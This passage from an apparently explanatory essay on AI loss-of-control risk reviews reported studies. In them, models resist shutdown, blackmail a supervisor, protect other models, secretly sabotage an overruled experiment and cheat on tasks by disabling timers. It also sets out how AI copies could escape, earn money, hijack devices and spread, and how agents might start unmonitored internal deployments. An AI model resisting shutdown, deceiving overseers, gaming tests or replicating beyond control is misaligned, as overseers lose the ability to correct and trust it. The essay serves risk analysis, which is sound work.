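The theorem assumes an agent that acts optimally and adds up rewards state by state. It also gives every shuffling of the rewards equal weight, whatever training would produce. It shows only that agents tend to keep their options open. Turner and colleagues describe the further step, that agents would gather resources at the expense of others, as a conjecture.

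### Objections to instrumental convergence

Thorstad challenges the counting argument by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in three quarters of the arrangements. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to stay in Dreamland forever, and developers could make AI safe by giving it more ways to count sheep. It seems more likely that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off. But in that case, we can't infer from counting states whether it would avoid shutdown either.

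The deeper problem is that training doesn't set goals at random. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that isn't just luck. I would reply that nothing guarantees that training pushes goals in the right direction.

Training in 80 hackable environments made Hacker-Opus more inclined to steal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that penalising power-seeking can also fail, because a system may learn to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching.

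A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley does not rely on counting goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out its six assumptions, most of which require the agent's preferences to be consistent in fairly standard ways. An agent that meets all six will reliably stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it expects to prefer the result of staying on, and will press the button itself if it prefers the result of shutdown. The assumption most worth questioning is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens next. A developer could try to train an agent that also cares about the interference itself.

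Even an agent that wants power may not want very much of it. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing from instrumental convergence to catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A system would do that only if it gave human control very little weight, or valued something else enough to outweigh it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises his work as showing that randomly chosen desires make some choices more likely but guarantee none of them.

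Tarsney defends part of the argument. He concludes that power is in a real sense a convergent goal, but that we often can't tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing what the agent wants. Instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If he is right, it is more useful for predicting the behavior of the very capable agents people worry about than that of today's agents.

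Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would misunderstand their instructions so badly. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. But understanding a rule doesn't ensure a system will follow it. In one simulation, Qi and colleagues told Hacker-Opus that it had access to the real internet and that outside targets were off limits. It attacked an outside system anyway, after describing that system as real.

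Still, a system like Hacker-Opus seems to want a high score on its current task, so it would have little use for power once the task is over. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that such systems are safer than ones with a shared long-term goal, because separate copies don't share a goal and modest rewards would satisfy many of them. It still predicts an enormous risk of loss of control if these systems become vastly more capable than people. They may also be hard to distinguish from more dangerous systems because, as OpenAI notes, a system may seek its grader's approval either for its own sake or to protect another goal from modification.

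### Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help them. The question is whether, by 2070, they will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures.

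Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. The last column shows what that overall probability would be if the premise in that row were certain and the other five probabilities stayed the same.

| Premise | Probability | Running total | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
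| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
| Some of the misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

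The outcome in the fourth row would already count as at least Bounded loss of control on Apollo Research's scale, and by Carlsmith's figures it is more than twice as likely as the final catastrophe.

He put the third premise at only 40 per cent because developers might train out most harmful power-seeking and ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release. He was more pessimistic about the fourth, since he expected the least cautious developers to take the risk and others to follow. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than humans losing control.

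In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Someone who thinks that such systems are already here or certain to come, and that companies clearly want to build them, can set the first two premises to 100 per cent. That change alone raises the result to 9.9 per cent.

The third and fifth premises matter more because people disagree about them more. If Thorstad's objections persuaded someone to lower both from 40 to 10 per cent, the result would fall to 0.3 per cent. Raising both to 80 per cent would give 21 per cent. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for the premises produced results ranging from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he describes his estimate as unstable.

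### Do six premises make the answer too low?

People are often reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent would give a conclusion that rests on ten premises a probability of at most 35 per cent, even if every premise were obviously true. People may also give later premises too low a probability because it is hard to imagine fully that the earlier ones have come true. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith acknowledges all three problems, and says he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises.

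He replies that using fewer premises can hide how many things must happen. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises: that such systems are possible (65 per cent), that alignment is much harder than misalignment (35 per cent), and that misaligned systems then cause the catastrophe (20 per cent). The product is 4.6 per cent, close to his original result. But he had the first answer in mind and tried to keep his figures consistent, so the agreement isn't strong evidence.

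Dividing up the problem differently can also push the answer in the opposite direction. If staying safe required six things to go right, each with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance of safety would be only 53 per cent. Multiplying is valid in either case, provided that the list includes everything that has to happen and each probability assumes the earlier things have happened.

Carlsmith also gives reasons his estimate could be too high. His scenario is one very specific way the future could go, and most of the people he discusses it with are already worried about AI.

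### Tests of shutdown resistance

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) tested whether thirteen leading models would resist shutdown. Each model was given a series of maths problems, which it fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, the model learned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. It counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

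When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its resistance to 2 per cent. Models obeyed the instruction less when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. In the worst case, Schlatter and colleagues found resistance 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

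Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, repeated the test at Google DeepMind and found that the resistance to shutdown disappeared once the instructions clearly put shutdown first. This held even when they told the model it would be wiped and replaced. They concluded that the models had faced conflicting instructions and had no innate "survival drive".

That is good evidence against a survival drive, but the instrumental convergence argument doesn't require one. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing what the argument predicts. A clear instruction stopped this behaviour, which is more reassuring because it suggests that these models don't value the task above everything else.

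### Tests of harm to operators

In a 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Critics thought the set-up was contrived. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the aim was to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that earlier results of this kind came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Companies almost never use such language, and without it, scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing.

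But some newer tests found misbehaviour without such prompts. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down*, describes a study in which researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave seven models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven sometimes protected the other model. When Gemini 3 Flash had previously worked well with the other model, it disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another server in up to 97 per cent of trials.

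When no other model was present, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in only 1 per cent of trials, which fits DeepMind's finding. Instrumental convergence doesn't easily explain why models saved other models, since doing so did nothing to help with the assigned task. The researchers don't know the cause, but the possibilities they suggest include role-playing and an overly broad idea of harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part and called the shutdown unethical.

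In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) also found models acting on ethical objections. In their scenario, a research agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and the project lead has overruled the objection. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them, in one case by replacing a data file with zeros so that the experiment appeared to succeed but changed nothing. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly, and the eleventh did so once. Open interference was more common, and Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs.

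Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenario until they found failures, partly by using Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, so their rates are weak evidence of how often such failures would happen in ordinary use. Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so its suspicion doesn't obviously explain the sabotage, though the numbers are small.

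Artificial tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Hacker-Opus attacked outside systems in all the simulations modelled on real incidents, yet Qi and colleagues say it was very hard to detect anything wrong with it using normal behavioural tests.

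## AI systems that copy themselves beyond their developer's reach

A misaligned system could get more access by waiting for people to grant it, or by setting up copies of itself on computers its developer doesn't control. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, described the second possibility in November 2024 as the *rogue replication* threat model. In this threat model, a copy of an AI system leaves its developer's control, earns or steals money, obtains computing power, runs more copies and survives attempts to shut it down. This route to vulnerability depends less on human permission than any other, because the system obtains access for itself.

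*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), by the team that became METR, called this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". As the paper described it, this ability didn't require a model to escape by itself, since its weights could also leak or be stolen.

### What each step requires

If only the developer holds a model's weights, someone or something has to copy them off the developer's servers, and the files are large. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 122 billion parameters (individual weights), which took up about 119 gigabytes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At the same ratio, 5 trillion parameters would take up about 5 terabytes.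 A developer can cap how much data leaves its servers, and a transfer of that size should be easy to notice.

Openly released weights remove this step. Anyone can download them, and no company can recall them. A person could then start a rogue population on purpose, and safety training would offer little protection because further training can remove it, as Air and colleagues point out. Open models are also not far behind closed ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released about four months earlier.

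A closed-weight system could also install an open-weight model elsewhere instead of copying itself. That would be much easier, but the new model might not share its goals, so a misaligned system would have less reason to do it. People trying to shut down the running copies would face nearly the same problem in either case.

Next, the copy needs an income, perhaps from freelance work or cybercrime. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that agents could soon pay for their own operation, and notes that people already use them for trading and freelancing. Banks check their customers' identities, but an agent can hold cryptocurrency without a bank. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that the mere ability to access cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money can still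 freeze an account.

If the copy has money, it can rent computing power. Air and colleagues put the rental price of an A100, a data-centre chip that can run a model with 27 billion parameters, at $1 to $2 an hour. Cloud companies can refuse customers they can't identify and close accounts linked to fraud. Breaking into other people's computers avoids both payment and identity checks, but the copy then has to find machines it can reach that have an exploitable flaw and powerful enough chips. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck. Owners can make the search harder by fixing known flaws.

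Each new copy must then be able to repeat the process, or the population stops growing. Installing a model leaves signs that a network's owner can look for, such as very large file transfers and unusual activity on the chips. But in Air and colleagues' tests each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intruder. Once copies are running on many people's machines, defenders would have to find every copy or remove something all the copies depend on, such as a payment channel or a security flaw they exploit.

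### From separate skills to working copies

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a test with 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, installing a model on new computers, and remaining on those computers. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families. But it had ten attempts at each task and had to succeed only once. A model with a 7 per cent chance of success on each attempt has about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at the other tasks.

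RepliBench scored each skill separately, so it couldn't show whether a model could combine them. In February 2026 the Safety Report still described combining the skills needed for loss of control, over long periods and in real environments, as beyond current systems. Three months later Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, published a test of the whole process against easy targets. They told an agent to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. Open models copied themselves. The Claude models couldn't access their own weights, so they installed the open model Qwen3.5-122B instead.

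| Model | What it copied | Took full control of the server | Installed a working copy | Same, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 58% | 33% | 27% |

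Breaking into a machine was easier for the models than getting a working copy running on it. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the files. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but rarely got the copy to respond, and Opus 4.6 mostly managed both. In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

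Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The agents also knew which server to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less scary on a company network with even moderate monitoring. That seems right. The best result in the table also isn't strictly self-replication, because Opus 4.6 was installing a weaker model.

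Later tests used more varied machines. In August, the AI research newsletter Import AI (2026) described a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself) that used an AI agent to attack its targets and ran on the infrastructure it had taken over. The newsletter reported that full attacks succeeded about 37 per cent of the time.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) describes tests at Anthropic on much cheaper hardware. The researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. They set it up themselves, and it ran very slowly, at 0.39 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second. They also tested whether a model could spread through a simulated network of eight Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of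 the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

Gregory Kurtzer, a software executive whom Nolan quotes, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without a password. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that Zhou and Freeman call the results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". An adaptation of the scenario *AI 2027* had depicted such systems spreading from mid-2026.

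GLM-5.2 installed a model with only 8 billion parameters on each device, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*. This model was small enough to run there but lacked the skill to spread further, and GLM-5.2 itself was too large for such devices. Zhou and Freeman forecast that one model will soon be both small enough and skilled enough, and some of their evidence supports this. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, their success at this kind of setup rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent.

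Palisade's and Anthropic's tests measured capability, since researchers asked the models to replicate. The evidence on propensity is mixed. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as models' measured replication ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. They also cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and were under operational pressure. Propensity matters less for open models, because a person can instruct them to replicate. So far, few criminals seem able to make good use of this. When GLM-5.2 was new, researchers told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that many of the AI-made attacks they had seen outside the laboratory were not very good.

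### When a population would grow

A low success rate doesn't mean that a population would die out, because a copy can keep trying. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, compare additions with losses. In each round, every copy tries to add others. It succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ copies on average. Meanwhile a fraction μ of the existing copies disappears, perhaps because defenders find them or their money runs out. The population grows if

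κ × q > μ

If each success adds one copy and defenders remove one copy in twenty per round, the number of copies grows at any success rate above 5 per cent. Both Qwen models in the table would exceed that rate, though only against targets as easy as Palisade's.

If the copies work together, a larger group may also be better at breaking in. Growth then depends on the size of the group, and the population takes off above a critical number of copies:

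N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a tested group of N_ref copies, p_crit is the break-even rate μ/κ, and β measures how much cooperation helps. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 per cent of the time and would need 20 per cent to break even. They set β at 0.035, so doubling the group lowers its failure rate only from 90 to about 88 per cent. With these values, a group of 16 would die out and any group larger than 463 would grow.

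This threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. If defenders removed copies one and a half times as fast, the break-even rate would be 30 per cent and the threshold about 21,000 copies. If cooperation helped twice as much instead, the threshold would be 86 copies. The model also assumes that suitable machines never run out and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, both of which favour growth. It therefore can't show where the danger begins, but it does give a good reason not to rely on tests of small groups. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16.

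### How much computing power it could get

Zhou and Freeman estimated how many copies of an AI system could run on hijacked devices and how much text they could produce, according to figures reported by 华尔街见闻. They based the estimate on Kimwolf, a criminal network of more than 2 million infected devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. At 15 devices per copy, a network that size could run about 133,000 copies. Together these would produce 80,000 tokens a second, as much as 40 H100s, which are data-centre chips more powerful than A100s.

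That total implies 0.6 tokens a second for each copy. At the 0.39 tokens a second measured on the TV boxes, the total would fall to 52,000 tokens a second, the output of 26 H100s. Growth would also be slow. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If copies doubled every three days, a single copy would take about seven weeks to become 133,000.

Forty H100s is not much computing power. At the prices Air and colleagues give, renting them would cost $100 to $160 an hour, or about $0.9 million to $1.4 million a year. An agent that could steal that much money could rent as much computing power as 2 million hijacked devices provide, and could run far more capable models on it. The hijacked TV boxes would be much harder to shut down, though, because nobody can disconnect 2 million of them at once, while a cloud company can cut off rented GPUs by closing an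 account.

A population of AI copies that made $10 million a year and spent it all on renting GPUs could keep 570 to 1,140 A100s running around the clock, each with a copy of Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100s, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, so the same income would pay for only 143 to 228 copies of it. Doubling the number of copies wouldn't necessarily double the income, because they would compete for the same jobs and victims.

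### Whether loss of control requires replication

Researchers disagree about how much replication matters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that it could make loss of control permanent, because shutting down servers would no longer work and copies better at hiding or making money would gradually replace the others. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* includes replication among eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for loss of control. It rated the evidence "Speculative" because the two studies it reviewed had conflicting results, but both studies predate Palisade's and Anthropic's tests.

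Some companies now give replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally made it a trigger for stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues report that the 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. In Palisade's test, however, most of the Claude models failed at a step other than hacking the server. A company that measured only hacking would have seen almost no difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. This weakens the argument that replication adds little to the danger of hacking ability, which would justify giving it less weight.

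Developers could lose control of an AI system even if it never copied itself beyond their reach. The electricity company's agent described earlier could black out a region without copying itself. A misaligned system could also start unauthorised agents on its developer's own computers, which are better than any it could afford to rent.

Replication mainly affects how long harm persists, not how severe it is. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an AI specialist quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, describes a system like Palisade's as "more a worm with a planner attached". A population of small models on TV boxes might be about as harmful as existing criminal networks and much harder to remove.

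An AI system that can copy itself would become more dangerous if it could also improve itself. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* suggests that copies could use their resources to retrain themselves and possibly to train more advanced successors. The equivalent of 40 H100s would be far too little to train a leading model, so a population of copies would need a lot of money or access to a data centre before that became a serious possibility.

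## Unauthorised AI agents inside the companies that build them

A misaligned AI system could find computing power without leaving the company that built it. The companies that build the leading systems have large data centres and use new models there, often long before releasing them. A rogue deployment running inside the company without anyone's knowledge could skip the hardest steps of replication. It would not need to earn income, hijack TV boxes or move terabytes of weights off the developer's servers.

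METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was the first outside assessment of this risk across several companies. It covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

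Safety tests usually cover one model shortly before its release. METR instead assessed whole companies, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives good reasons for doing so. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a model is still in internal use, and they depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every deployment, as on the model.

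METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, which depend mostly on capability. Motive is whether they might attempt such actions, or their propensity. Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards, so it depends on the agents' access and any weakness in those safeguards. The categories overlap a little. For example, *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes among the agents' means the ability to take roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for could use. That ability depends on permissions as well as skill.

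The framework also leaves out pure malfunctions, because METR was assessing the risk from misalignment. An agent that started some helpers and failed to stop them could produce a rogue deployment without any motive.

### Means

METR tested models on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and on eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. 80,000 Hours reports that the best models completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete versions of this task that would take people weeks.

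Task length is a rough measure, though. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The range was wide because the model solved some of the hardest problems in the test suite, so METR had too few failures to find the limit of the model's abilities. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

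Agents did best on tasks where progress is easy to check, such as rewriting a program, looking for security flaws or making code run faster. On these tasks, an agent can try something, see whether the score went up and try again. Agents did much worse on tasks that need strategic judgement, stealth or a sense of what an opponent will do. In one trial that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 was told to make as much money as it could with $5,000, four days and internet access, and it made nothing in four runs.

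A rogue deployment requires setting up machines and running agents on them, which is ordinary engineering with quick feedback at every step. It also requires staying hidden, which offers very little feedback because an agent that makes a mistake may learn of it only when someone shuts it down.

### Motive

The main evidence of motive is that agents cheat. They "routinely attempted to cheat" on METR's hardest tasks, and Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at a hard enough version of one METR programming task. One agent that was supposed to speed up a program disabled the timer instead. Another that was supposed to recreate a program from scratch tried to run the original secretly in the background.

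The 80 per cent figure is for one model on one very hard task, so it is weak evidence about everyday work. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from Secure AI Now, reports a broader figure from METR, which found cheating in at least 16 per cent of the runs that had appeared to succeed on the longest tasks. Cheating also makes the evidence about means look stronger than it is. If an agent appears to solve 50 long tasks and 16 per cent of those solutions are fake, it has solved 42.

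In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR also lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests and 24 from public documents, and participating companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and gave little weight to staged demonstrations like the blackmail experiment with Claude 4. It thinks most of the publicly reported incidents happened in real use.

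METR assessed how far the agent in each incident knowingly went beyond its task and what it did to avoid detection. Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

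That last finding offers limited reassurance, because an agent that erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. The list also can't be used to rank companies. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each model, supplied 21 of the 44 cases, but this may only mean that Anthropic discloses more.

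One incident shows how cheating might lead to a rogue deployment. Opus 4.6 was supposed to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, but the account it was given had run out of credit. It noted that the scorer checked only the output, then searched the internet for a free AI model and used that instead. Agents often have limited computing power, and 80,000 Hours argues that this is the main reason an agent in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment. Extra computing power makes an agent more likely to finish its task and earn approval.

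Wanting to finish a task is a fairly modest motive. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that takes extra machines to finish a job has little reason to keep them afterwards, and Redwood Research makes a similar argument about systems that seek only a high score. METR attributes the limits on rogue deployments to a lack of means, but the lack of a lasting motive probably limited them too. That may change if companies give agents projects that run for months, because even an agent that cares only about its task would then benefit from keeping what it took.

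### Opportunity

An employee's agent at these companies could usually use the employee's normal tools, including those for starting jobs on the company's cloud machines. Model weights were better protected at some of the companies. 80,000 Hours reports that in May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights, Google was planning a similar rule, and Meta had none that 80,000 Hours knew of. An agent using one employee's permissions would therefore find it hard to copy itself out of Anthropic or OpenAI. The rule would do less to stop it from starting more agents inside the company if it could already use the model through the company's own tools.

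The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and an agent could in principle disable or fool it.

The most encouraging evidence is METR's finding that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning, or chains of thought, for hard tasks. A model planning something complicated would therefore probably have to write the plan down where a monitor could read it. The companies shared details of their models' architecture, which showed that the best models could not do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. METR also tested models on four benchmarks without letting them reason in writing, and ran experiments on how misleading the written reasoning could be.

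This case depends partly on the companies' assurance to METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training could produce reasoning that reads well but doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The safeguard would also weaken if a company adopted an architecture that let models do more reasoning without writing it down.

### Small deployments, but not robust ones

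METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

A small deployment of this kind would not be loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because the company could easily regain control once it noticed. On Apollo's scale it would probably count as a Deviation. It matters more as a first step, because unobserved agents could use the time to get more access.

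Keeping a rogue deployment running is much harder than starting one because it requires a long series of actions with no serious mistake. The agents would have to understand how they were being monitored, keep their login details working, set up backups, and keep cloud logs and billing records consistent with each other. Suppose this takes 50 steps, and an agent has a 5 per cent chance of exposing itself at each one. It would complete all 50 undetected about 8 per cent of the time. If the chance of exposure at each step fell to 1 per cent, it would succeed about 61 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a moderate gain in reliability could make a fragile deployment durable. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months".

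*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a later report by Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, in which an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues also report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Those deployments resemble the small deployment METR had in mind, though an agent that escapes a monitor may still be easy to find and stop. In July, OpenAI's agents had gone much further, breaking out of a test environment to attack another company, Hugging Face.

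### What the companies could withhold

The four companies could not veto METR's public report, although some had been able to veto earlier ones, but they could still influence it. Each could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its non-public information. The companies could also redact or anonymise that information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

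METR says it accepted this because it depends on good relations with the companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions.

These limits probably made the companies look better. METR still found that agents could start small rogue deployments, so that finding is fairly secure. Its finding that agents could not make those deployments robust is less certain, because it rests partly on the absence of worse incidents, and the companies controlled much of the information about those. Because companies could drop out silently, outsiders also can't tell whether one with worse results did so. The findings may not apply to developers that never took part.

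METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. That autumn it carried out some narrower assessments, not always on better terms. In October, its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues call this the most extensive independent assessment so far, but say that most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check on how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped partway through.

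After the July attack, METR also asked companies to log serious incidents and let independent researchers lead or review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers could run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Such investigations would help most in explaining why an agent misbehaved, which a short description in a system card rarely does.

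### Why AI research is a high-stakes setting

A rogue deployment at an electricity company could interfere with the power supply. At an AI company, agents work on the infrastructure and training of their own successors, so a failure can carry over into every later system. Pistillo and colleagues call this a *misalignment cycle* when the failure is misalignment.

By August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying to start a rogue deployment on any given day, the company would face about 11 attempts a year. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. Anthropic says Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of this work that the company measured. People still set the overall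 direction and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

An agent in this position could tamper with the data used to train a successor, or with the reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. It could slow down or subvert alignment research, or sabotage safety tests so that the company gave its new model too much access without learning it was misaligned. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists sabotage of internal research and unauthorised copying of model weights among the main harms. Copying the weights would again lead to rogue replication, starting from a much more capable model than one that fits on a TV box.

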